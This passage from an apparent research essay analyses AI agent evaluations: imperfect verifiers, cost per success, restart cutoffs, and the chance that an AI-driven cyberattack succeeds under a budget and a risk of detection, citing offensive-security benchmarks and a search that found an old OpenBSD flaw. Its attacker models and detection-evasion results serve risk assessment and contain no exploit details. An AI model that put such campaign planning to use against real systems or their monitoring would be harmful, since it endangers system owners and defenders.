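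The earlier pool of tasks, whose success probabilities follow a Beta(0.5, 2) distribution, gives a similar limit when f is 2 percent. Another attempt is worthwhile while p exceeds 4f(1 − p), which here means while p is above 7.4 percent. The expected p is 0.5/6.5, or 7.7 percent, after four rejected attempts and 6.7 percent after five, so we should stop after the fifth.

The same tests can accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. An evaluator who changes the model therefore has to measure f again. This finding is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who looked at the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the weak model solved 10 percent of problems and the strong one 90 percent, Iyengar's values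 of f would make 12 percent of the weak model's accepted programs wrong, but only 3 percent of the strong model's.

### The cost of a correct solve

Let C be the average cost of an attempt, v the cost of checking it, and m the probability that the verifier rejects a correct answer. Suppose also that each false acceptance costs L to discover and undo, after which we start again. The expected cost M of a correct solve satisfies

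M = C + v + (1 − p)fL + (1 − (1 − m)p) · M,

which gives

M = (C + v + (1 − p)fL) / ((1 − m)p).

For attempts that cost $1 and succeed 5 percent of the time:

| Verifier | Cost per correct solve |
|---|---|
| Perfect and free | $20 |
| Each check costs 20 cents | $24 |
| It also misses half of the correct answers | $48 |
| It also accepts 2 percent of wrong answers, at $50 each | $86 |

Missed successes double the number of attempts and give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer, so the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 72 to 57 percent. That share depends on the ratio f/(1 − m).

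If L is zero, f drops out of the cost formula, because a false acceptance then costs no more than a rejection. An evaluator who counts every accepted answer as correct will still report too low a cost. With free checks and no missed successes, the cost per accepted answer is $1/0.069, or $14.49, while the cost per correct answer is $20.

Attempts that reach the cutoff without an answer cannot be wrongly accepted, so the share of attempts that give a wrong answer replaces 1 − p in these formulas. If someone has to check every attempt, including the unfinished ones, v acts like a set-up cost and favours longer cutoffs.

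Checking can take far longer than the attempt. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, models an expert who reviews an AI draft and asks for another if it is not good enough. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which reanalyses its figures, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes per draft, and graders prefer its draft to the expert's work 39 percent of the time. The formula gives (4.5 + 109)/0.39, or 291 minutes per acceptable draft, which is 1.39 times as fast as working without AI. Even with instant drafts, review would take 279 minutes per acceptable draft. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake.

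AI reviewers are much cheaper. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), 270 reviews of code patches cost $23.30 with Claude Opus and $1.23 with Claude Haiku, or about 9 cents and half a cent each, excluding the cost of the machines. A quick AI review can also save time when it comes before a slower test. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026), such a review added 5.6 seconds for a correct patch and saved 8.8 seconds for a faulty one, so it saves time on average if more than 39 percent of patches are faulty (5.6/(5.6 + 8.8)). The share of faulty patches among retries on hard tasks is well above that threshold, so reviewing them first saves time if their faults are as easy to spot as the ones planted in the experiment.

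### How good are the verifiers for agents?

The official tests of SWE-bench Verified accept some wrong patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran each project's full set of developer tests on patches from three tools and found that 7.8 percent of the accepted patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used strengthened tests and rejected 19.8 percent of 11,041 accepted patches from 30 leading agents. Some of those may have been correct, since stricter tests can also reject correct patches. If 19.8 percent of accepted patches are wrong, an agent with a reported score of 70 percent really solves about 56 percent of tasks, and the official tests accept nearly a third of its wrong patches.

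Outside a benchmark, a coding agent often has to write its own tests. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, ran such tests on 82,579 patches for 619 software issues. The last two columns below apply the formulas to an agent whose patches are correct 30 percent of the time, and count every wrong patch that the tests did not reject as accepted:

| Author of the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Accepted patches that are correct | Attempts per correct acceptance |
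|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 100% | 0% | 30% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50% | 89% | 65% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 86% | 67% | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 74% | 56% | 4.4 |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches, but Opus 5's tests would give a slightly higher share of correct patches with fewer attempts. These are averages over issues chosen to be difficult to test, so results may be better on ordinary issues.

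One of the issues concerned network addresses in the web server Caddy. GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error message for an empty setting, although neither the issue nor the official tests do, so it rejected a correct patch.

A verifier can make results worse. Iyengar used recorded attempts by a software agent, with a language model as the verifier to estimate whether each patch was correct. When the agent had one attempt, submitting every patch solved 32.5 percent of issues, while submitting only the patches the verifier accepted solved 25.1 percent. The verifier rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to make up for them. Iyengar's proposed method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

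Checking an answer several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On graduate-level science questions, the majority vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers per question, raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

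Agents also have trouble choosing among their own attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised the chance of at least one success by about half, but the agents often failed to pick the successful attempt. GPT-5, as an outside judge, generally did worse than the agents themselves. Results were better in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where a model chose among three attempts at each of 400 difficult web searches. It achieved about 70 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. The difference may be because facts that are hard to find can be easy to confirm.

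### Resubmitting with and without feedback

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much an agent gains from knowing whether its answer is right. Their agents could submit up to 999 answers within one run. In one condition, they learned after each submission whether it was correct, or received a partial score on HealthBench. In the other, they learned only that the answer had been saved. In both, a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, or good enough on HealthBench. The table shows how many percentage points the submissions after the first one added:

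| Benchmark | With feedback | Without feedback | Significant effect of feedback on success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 | Yes |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 | No |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 | No |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 | No |

The experiment included only 12 FrontierMath problems, so it could easily have missed a real effect on them. Feedback probably matters most on Humanity's Last Exam because the agents had no tools to test an answer. *More compute, more capability*, a blog post from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the related finding that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

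Even the gains without feedback depend on the evaluator's verifier to find the correct answer among all the submissions, whereas a user would have to choose one. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered most of McFadyen and colleagues' scores. HealthBench scores fell the most, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models usually kept a correct patch, so a user who takes the last submission should get most of the 12.7-point gain. In a small pilot, using a language model to select one submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

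A language model graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, so false acceptances could have inflated the gains. McFadyen and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts with those of two stronger models and found that it had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. At that rate of false acceptance, the errors would add at most about 0.5 points over ten attempts.

HealthBench scores were much noisier. On a scale where full marks are 1, the grader's score was more than 0.2 too high on 17 percent of the submissions checked and more than 0.2 too low on 18 percent. A task counts as solved if any run scores above a threshold, so errors in the agent's favour affect the result more than errors against it, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out. Some of the large HealthBench gain from ten separate runs may therefore be noise.

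### Which retry scores carry over to users

A published retry score applies to a user who can recognise success as well as the evaluator can:

| Task | What the user can check | Score that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Capture a flag | The flag itself | Any success, with feedback |
| Prove a formal statement | The proof, with a proof checker | Any success, with feedback |
| Repair software | Existing tests and the agent's own, but not the benchmark's hidden tests | The last or a selected submission, without feedback |
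| Answer an expert question | Often very little | The first, last or a selected submission, without feedback |
| Write a professional document | The document, through expert review | Any acceptable draft, with review time and mistakes included |

A proof checker has no false acceptances in the sense used here, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. FrontierMath's verifier instead compares the agent's result with a known answer, which a researcher working on an open problem would not have.

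The same distinction applies to the restart experiments on coding agents. The system by Wang and colleagues that kept an abandoned attempt's edits never used the hidden tests to decide whether to restart, so its improvement does not depend on having those tests. Reset-and-Discard, which drops each task once it is solved, does need a reliable verifier. With a poor one, it would also drop tasks the agent got wrong, and the hardest tasks would be the most likely to be dropped with a wrong answer.

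## What does one solve cost?

An agent that succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts may seem incapable, but if each attempt costs $1, it produces a solution for $100 on average. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report this figure, the *expected cost per success*, alongside the success rate. The estimate is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successful ones. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gives results for a leading model on two of its own challenges, where a captured flag confirms each success:

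| Challenge | Success rate | Average attempt | Average successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

A solution costs over four times as much on the second challenge, even though the model succeeds more than twice as often there. This is partly because Irregular capped attempts at 100 iterations on the first challenge and 1,000 on the second.

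Successful attempts cost less than average because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed attempts tend to continue until the cap. Let p be the success rate, s the average cost of a successful attempt and f the average cost of a failed one. The average attempt costs ps + (1 − p)f, so on the second challenge f must be about $41.60. There are (1 − p)/p failures for each success, which gives

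expected cost per success = s + f · (1 − p)/p.

On the second challenge, one solve costs $7.15 for the successful attempt plus $41.60 for each of about 23 failed attempts. The successful attempt accounts for less than 1 percent of the total.

### A price for one restart policy

Total spending divided by the number of successes estimates E[min(T, t)]/F(t), the cutoff formula derived earlier, with t set to the evaluator's cap. This is the expected cost per solve under a restart policy that runs every unsuccessful attempt to the cap, and a different cutoff may lower it.

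Irregular's figures show that stopping attempts earlier would make a solution cheaper for the challenge in the second row. Successful attempts cost $7.15 on average, so at least half of them cost no more than twice that, $14.30. Stopping every attempt at $14.30 would therefore keep the success rate at 2.08 percent or higher, and a solution would cost at most about $690, compared with $965. If every success cost close to $7.15, a cutoff just above that amount would lower the cost to about $172. On the first challenge, successful attempts cost nearly as much as failed ones, so the same argument doesn't guarantee any saving.

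The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular have also calculated the cost per success at a range of budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, both ran hacking challenges with much larger limits than usual (50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular). On difficult challenges, the cost per success fell as the budget grew, reached a minimum, and then rose. AISI attributes the rise to extra spending on attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal error or followed a fruitless path. AISI recommends looking for the minimum, which amounts to looking for the best fixed cutoff.

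The minimum can come long before the success rate stops rising. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. Suppose that a single task has a curve of this shape through those two points:

F(t) = 0.05 + 0.0777 · ln(t/2),

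where t is in millions of tokens and F is zero below about 1.05 million. The cutoff formula then gives:

| Cutoff, in tokens | Probability of success | Expected tokens per solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5.0% | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30.0% | 129 million |

A cutoff of about 3 million tokens gives the lowest cost per solve, although an attempt with 50 million tokens is almost four times as likely to succeed. An evaluator who raises the cap from 3 to 50 million tokens would measure a higher success rate and report a cost per solve 3.6 times as high. Both results would be correct, but the reported cost would not be the minimum.

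AISI's measured curves combine several tasks, so the cutoff at a curve's minimum may be a bad one for some of those tasks. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. With a cutoff of 3 million, an agent might never solve them. Long attempts are therefore still worth running, since an evaluator can use their records to calculate the cost at every shorter cutoff. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

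The best cutoff also depends on the model. On the scientific programming tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose by only 2.0 percentage points between minutes 20 and 60, while Qwen3.8 Max's rose by 30.2. Stopping at 20 minutes would eliminate few of Astra's successes but a large share of Qwen's.

A cap can also be too low. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents write and update software tests, with a target cap of $3 per task. On the updating tasks, SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 73.2 percent of the time, but only 18.1 percent if attempts that cost more than $1 count as failures. Lowering the cap from $3 to $1 can't cut the average cost of an attempt by more than two thirds, but it cut the success rate by about three quarters, so it would raise the cost per success by at least about a third. For Claude Code with the same model, success fell less, from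 86.1 to 54.8 percent, so the $1 cap could either raise or lower the cost per success.

### How much to set aside

Someone who sets aside exactly the expected cost has a good chance of running out of money first. On Irregular's encryption challenge, the probability that k independent attempts all fail is 0.983^k. At $3.81 per attempt, the budgets are:

| Chance of at least one success | Attempts | Spending |
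|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | $156 |
| 64% | 59 | $225 |
| 90% | 135 | $514 |
| 95% | 175 | $667 |
| 99% | 269 | $1,025 |

Repeating attempts until one succeeds costs no more than about $156 half the time, and more than about $667 one time in twenty. A budget equal to the mean cost leaves a 36 percent chance of no solve. When success is rare, the median cost is about 0.7 times the mean, and a 95 percent chance of success requires a budget of about three times the mean. On the network challenge, the median is about $680 and the budget for a 95 percent chance is about $2,850.

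*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) summarises such budgets in one number, the *negative log failure likelihood per dollar*:

λ = −ln(1 − p)/c,

where c is the cost of an attempt. Spending B dollars leaves a probability of about e^(−λB) that every attempt fails. The budget for a 95 percent chance of success is therefore ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For the encryption challenge, λ is 0.0045 per dollar.

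If p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the cutoff with the highest λ also has the lowest expected cost. When attempts often succeed, the two cutoffs can differ. For the modified Agent A from the discussion of limited budgets, $1 attempts have the lower expected cost, but $10 attempts have the higher λ (0.120 compared with 0.105, if we charge each attempt its full cutoff), which is why they are more likely to succeed within $20.

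*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* also used this measure to compare independent attempts with an agent that queries the same model repeatedly within one run. The agent had a much lower λ. Its cost grew faster than the number of queries, as we would expect if it reread a growing record with each query.

The cost of an attempt also varies. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run of a coding task generally cost twice as much as the cheapest run of the same task. These differences average out for someone who may need 175 attempts. The number of attempts until the first success creates far more uncertainty.

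### Cost-of-pass and the price of an expert

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) applied the same ratio to individual problems in *Cost-of-Pass*. A model's *cost-of-pass* on a problem is the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt is correct. They estimated it for ten models from 2024 and early 2025, with eight attempts at each of up to 128 problems from six datasets.

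If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Erol and colleagues therefore take the lower of the model's cost-of-pass and a human expert's fee for each problem, then average the results. They put the fee at $20 for a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and $58 for a graduate-level science question.

On hard problems, this average can be almost entirely the expert's $20 fee multiplied by the fraction of problems left unsolved. OpenAI's o3-mini cost about 2 cents per attempt on the 2024 AIME problems and answered 77 percent correctly, so dividing total spending by correct answers would give less than 3 cents per solve. Its average under the method of Erol and colleagues was $2.03. Three unsolved problems out of 30 would account for $2.00 of that. GPT-4o's average was $14.01, and 21 unsolved problems would account for $14.00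 of it.

The result therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes. A problem that o3-mini solves 5 percent of the time would cost about 40 cents per solution. But eight attempts would all fail 66 percent of the time, and the calculation would then put the cost at $20. The method also assumes that the user knows in advance when to go straight to the expert. In practice, the user would first pay for some failed attempts, which hardly matters at 2 cents each but would matter at $40 each.

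Erol and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over three or four answers brought no economic benefit on any of the six datasets. Three answers cost three times as much as one, so voting lowers the cost-of-pass only if it more than triples the accuracy. But cost-of-pass assumes a reliable verifier, so this result does not show that voting is a waste of money without one, which is when voting is mainly useful. Having the model predict a token budget for its answer and then work within it produced savings on all six datasets, ranging from 0.2 to 67 percent.

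### When one ratio covers several tasks

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks at $1 per attempt and succeeds on 50 percent of attempts at the first and 1 percent at the second. A solution costs $2 on average for the first task and $100 for the second, so the average across the two tasks is $51. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each task and pools the results, it expects 51 successes for $200, or $3.92 per success.

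The pooled ratio is low because 50 of the 51 successes come from the easy task. The ratio is the correct cost per success for someone who spreads attempts evenly over both tasks and values every success equally, including repeated solutions to the easy one. Someone who needs both tasks solved should expect to pay $102.

Benchmark costs are often pooled in this way. On the 75 medical tasks in *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 38 successes for $136.15, or $3.58 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 43 for $353.89, or $8.23 each. Neither average gives the price of solving a task that the model failed. Opus's five additional successes cost another $217.74, or about $44 each. All these prices are somewhat too low because the recorded costs leave out grading, infrastructure and discarded attempts.

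Averaging the prices of individual tasks avoids pooling but creates the problem that Erol and colleagues faced, since one unsolved task makes the average infinite. A common solution is to leave out the unsolved tasks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports Irregular's results for GPT-5.2-Codex in this form:

| Type of challenge | Average success rate | Average cost per success, solved challenges only |
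|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | $5.90 |
| Simulated network attacks | 79% | $32.80 |
| Avoiding detection | 49% | $17.90 |

The costs add useful information because the first two types have almost the same success rate but very different costs per solve. However, leaving out unsolved challenges makes the averages too low. Suppose a challenge like Irregular's encryption one has a true cost of $224 per solve. In 24 attempts, the model has a 66 percent chance of never succeeding, in which case the challenge is left out of the average. If the model succeeds once, the challenge is counted at $91.

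Selection also complicates comparisons between models. Suppose an old model solves one challenge for $10 and never solves another. A new model solves the first for $5 and the second for $100. The new model is better on both, but its average cost per solved challenge is $52.50, versus $10 for the old one. A fairer comparison would use the challenges that both models solve and list the newly solved ones separately.

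In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. That is clear progress, because solving additional, harder scenarios would tend to raise the average cost. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per success was level with GPT-5.5's or slightly above it. This result is harder to judge because GPT-5.6 Sol also solved a scenario that GPT-5.5 had not, which may have raised its average.

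Any price in dollars soon goes out of date. Erol and colleagues calculated the cost of solving a problem with the cheapest available model or a human expert. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this cost halved about every 2.6 months on one set of competition mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on AIME. Some tasks also have no price until a new model can solve them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which involve breaking into current commercial and open-source systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular suggests publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can apply current prices. An evaluator would still have to run the challenge again to learn whether a newer model needs fewer tokens.

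### Estimates from one or two successes

The cost of an attempt is much easier to estimate than the cost of a solution. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), token spending differed by a factor of only 1.34 between repeated runs of the same coding task. One 11-cent run was typically enough to predict spending on an unseen task, under other instructions and settings, to within 36 percent. The cost of a solution also depends on the success rate, and a single run gives far less information about a rate of 1 or 2 percent.

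When successes are rare, the uncertainty depends mainly on how many the evaluator has seen. The table shows standard 95 percent confidence intervals for estimates that all equal $1,000 per success:

| Successes observed | Total spending | 95 percent interval for the cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $180 to $39,500 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $280 to $8,300 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $430 to $3,100 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $540 to $2,100 |
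| 30 | $30,000 | $700 to $1,500 |

The upper limits are far above the estimate because a single success could easily be luck. An agent whose true cost is $39,500 per solve still has a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in $1,000 of spending.

Irregular does not give the number of attempts behind its two examples, but a success rate of 4.16 percent would fit one success in 24. The 95 percent interval for the success rate would then run from 0.1 to 21 percent, and at $40.18 per attempt, the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. With two successes in 48 attempts, the cost interval would be $280 to $7,900. Either way, $965 is only a rough estimate of the cost per success. The possible saving from a shorter cutoff is just as uncertain, because it is based on the cost of the same one or two successes.

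If an agent never succeeds, the estimated cost per success is infinite, but the amount spent still gives a lower limit. With no successes after spending S dollars, we can be 95 percent confident that the cost per success is at least about S/3. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent on an unsolved challenge, and contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. For these tasks, the rule gives lower limits of about $3,300 and 67 cents per success. Both limits apply only to the model, tools and cap used in the test.

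### A thousand runs and one old flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which the successful run cost far less than all the runs together. The Anthropic researchers used the company's Mythos Preview model to look for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary internet connections.

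The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. A buyer with $50 could have paid for about two or three average runs, with little chance of finding the flaw.

Counting one success gives a cost of about $20,000 per success, with a 95 percent interval of roughly $3,600 to $790,000. Even this estimate is hard to interpret, because Carlini and colleagues picked out the flaw afterwards as the most critical one the search had found. Any search that finds something has a most critical finding, so the count would have been one however many flaws it found. The search also produced several dozen other findings, most of them less serious. If there were 40 findings in all, the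 average cost was about $500 each.

The thousand runs also sampled many tasks with different chances of success. To avoid finding the same flaws repeatedly, Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Someone who already knew the right file could restart the agent on that file alone and might find the flaw for far less than $20,000. To estimate that cost, Carlini and colleagues would have to run the agent on the same file many times and count the failures too.

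A search that fails has no successful run to price. In the same work, several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. The search's total cost would still give a rough lower limit on the price of such an attack with the same model and method.

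## How likely is an attacker with a given budget to succeed?

A risk assessment needs the *budgeted success probability*, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once with a given budget, number of targets and consequences for failing. The average price of a solve does not give this probability. On Irregular's encryption challenge, for example, $381 buys about 100 attempts, which give an 82 percent chance of at least one success. If the first failure closes the target, the chance is 1.7 percent, whatever the budget.

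### Open targets and guarded targets

Irregular describes two threat models that correspond to these cases. In one, an attacker with limited resources tries many systems and needs only an occasional success. Failed attempts can leave the target unchanged, and defenders struggle to distinguish them from harmless traffic. Money is then the main obstacle, so the cost per success is a good measure of the risk.

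In the other case, a skilled group, often backed by a state, targets one specific live system. A failure can alert the defenders, cause legal or political trouble, or close that route permanently. Irregular argues that cost may matter less here than whether the attacker can reach a very high probability of success in a few attempts.

The two models can rank agents differently. Agent A can solve its task for $10 on average by making $1 attempts, while Agent B needs $16. But if the attacker has only one attempt, Agent B succeeds 50 percent of the time and Agent A at most 40 percent.

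### When a failed attempt can end the campaign

Many real cases probably lie between these extremes, with some failures going unnoticed. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and d the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign. The attacker gets to try again with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d), and so reaches attempt k with probability r^(k−1). Adding up the chances of success over N attempts gives

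P(success within N attempts) = p · (1 − r^N)/(1 − r).

If the attacker can keep going until a success or a detection, this becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The formula for a verifier that accepts wrong answers has the same form, because a false acceptance also stops the retries without a success. The table applies both formulas to Agent A:

| Situation | $1 attempts | $10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 10% | 40% |
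| $20 budget, no detection | 88% | 64% |
| $20 budget, d = 10% | 52% | 62% |
| Unlimited budget, d = 10% | 53% | 87% |

Without detection, the $1 attempts are both cheaper and more likely to succeed within $20. A 10 percent chance of detection makes the $10 attempts more likely to succeed within that budget, because a failed $1 attempt exposes the attacker as much as a failed $10 attempt, and the attacker needs more of them. With $20, the two policies are equally likely to succeed when d is about 6 percent. With an unlimited budget, any d above zero favours the cutoff with the highest success rate per attempt, however much each attempt costs.

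Longer attempts are therefore harder to defend against. To hold the attacker's eventual chance of success to 50 percent, defenders need an 11 percent chance of stopping the campaign after each failed $1 attempt, but a 67 percent chance after each failed $10 attempt.

The cost per success does not depend on d. A campaign of $1 attempts lasts 5.3 attempts on average and succeeds 53 percent of the time, so an attacker who moves to a similar target after each detection still pays $10 per success. With $10 attempts, the cost per success is still $22.75. Detection raises the number of targets needed per success to about 1.9 with $1 attempts and 1.15 with $10 attempts. With three independent targets, the $1 attempts have an 89 percent chance of at least one success.

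Irregular's example encryption challenge is much cheaper to solve than its network challenge, but detection can also make it the less likely of the two to be solved. If each failure has a 10 percent chance of ending the campaign, the attacker eventually solves the encryption challenge 15 percent of the time and the network challenge 30 percent of the time. The average campaign spends only $33 on the encryption challenge and $292 on the network challenge, so a larger budget would hardly help.

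These results assume that long and short attempts are equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that every dollar of unsuccessful activity has a 10 percent chance of exposing the attacker. With an unlimited budget, repeated $1 attempts by Agent A succeed 53 percent of the time, but repeated $10 attempts succeed only 27 percent, because most of them end in detection before the agent reaches its later solution. An assessor has to decide which assumption fits the target before judging which policy is most dangerous.

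Test results seldom provide a value for d, the chance that a failed attack alerts the system's defenders. Irregular notes that live systems have active defences and monitoring, which many evaluations lack. Some evaluations include separate tasks that test whether a model can avoid detection. On Irregular's tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, but these rates cannot be used as d for a particular system. Until someone measures d, an assessment should give results for a range of values.

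### Retrying one target or moving to the next

Suppose an agent succeeds on 10 percent of attempts, averaged over all targets. If every target is equally hard and attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success, whether the attacker uses them on one target or several.

Now suppose the agent succeeds half the time on one target in five and never on the others. The average is still 10 percent, and one attempt at each of ten randomly chosen targets still gives a 65 percent chance of success. But ten attempts at a single randomly chosen target give only a 20 percent chance, because four times out of five the attacker picks a target the agent cannot break into. On a guarded target, those retries would also raise the risk of detection.

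Attacks on different targets can also succeed or fail together. If all ten targets run the same software, and the agent either can or cannot find a way into it, the chance of at least one success falls back to 20 percent. When the attack does work, it works on about five of the ten. The expected number of successes is still one, so an assessor who cares about widespread damage needs to know how the successes cluster as well as how likely at least one is.

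When targets differ in difficulty, putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula for repeated attempts therefore overstates the danger to a single target. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gives figures showing how wide the uncertainty can be. Its agents ran three times on each challenge in Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1 percent with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent with a limit of $2.10.

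An attacker with $2.10 could make two $0.80 attempts instead of one long one. At least one would succeed 94 percent of the time if every challenge were equally hard, but only 76 percent of the time if the model always solved some challenges and never solved the rest. Two short attempts could therefore be more or less dangerous than one long attempt. The results of the three runs on each challenge would help determine which is more dangerous.

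The same uncertainty affects Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra on ten multi-stage attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, and it solved nine scenarios at least once. The average applies to an attacker who has one attempt at a randomly chosen scenario. The count of nine is closer to what an attacker with free retries could achieve, but it depends on how many runs Irregular made, which the published summary does not give. If the tenth scenario is impossible for Astra, allowing a second attempt would give an average success rate between 59 and 79 percent, depending on how evenly the successes were spread over the other nine.

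### What zero successes rule out

An agent that fails every attempt may still have a substantial chance of success. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success probability of an attempt is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate per attempt is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At that rate, an agent would fail n times in a row only 5 percent of the time. The bound is 26 percent after ten failures and close to 3/n for large n.

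The attacker may make many more attempts than the evaluator did, so the bound on a whole campaign can be much higher:

| Failures in the evaluation | Upper bound for one attempt | For 10 attempts | For 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

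If an evaluator spends S dollars on attempts that all fail, the upper bound (at 95 percent confidence) on the chance that an attacker with B dollars succeeds is about 1 − 0.05^(B/S), assuming both use the same agent and cutoff. An evaluator who spends as much as the attacker would can therefore rule out only probabilities above 95 percent. Lowering the bound below 10 percent takes about 28 times as many failed attempts as the attacker would make, and so about 28 times the attacker's budget.

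Evaluations commonly make five attempts per task, but five failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 45 percent. In one analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs solved it. This guards against lucky successes when measuring progress between models, but it underestimates risk. An agent with a 20 percent chance of success per attempt would fail to meet this standard 74 percent of the time, yet it would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

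The same bound applies to the failure rate when every attempt succeeds. *Cybench*, an online summary of Anthropic's results on that benchmark, lists a perfect score for Mythos Preview from 10 attempts at each challenge. Ten successes in a row on a challenge are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. That would hardly matter to an attacker who can retry without penalty, but it could matter a great deal to one with a single chance.

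An agent that solves none of the challenges in a sample may still be able to solve others like them. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group of Irregular's FrontierCyber. If those seven were a random sample of challenges of this kind, Astra might still solve up to 35 percent of them under the same test conditions.

Some scores of zero result from refusals and do not measure ability. In the experiments by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 scored 0 percent on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4 percent because it refused 106 attempts and succeeded in the other 11, although those may have been on easier challenges. Such scores describe the model together with its safeguards, so they give no upper bound on what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards.

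For its biology tests, OpenAI also reports a second score that counts refusals as successes, to give a conservative upper limit on ability. Reporting Fable 5's Cybench result this way would give a range from 0 to 100 percent, which accurately reflects how little the test established about its abilities.

### Solves that come late

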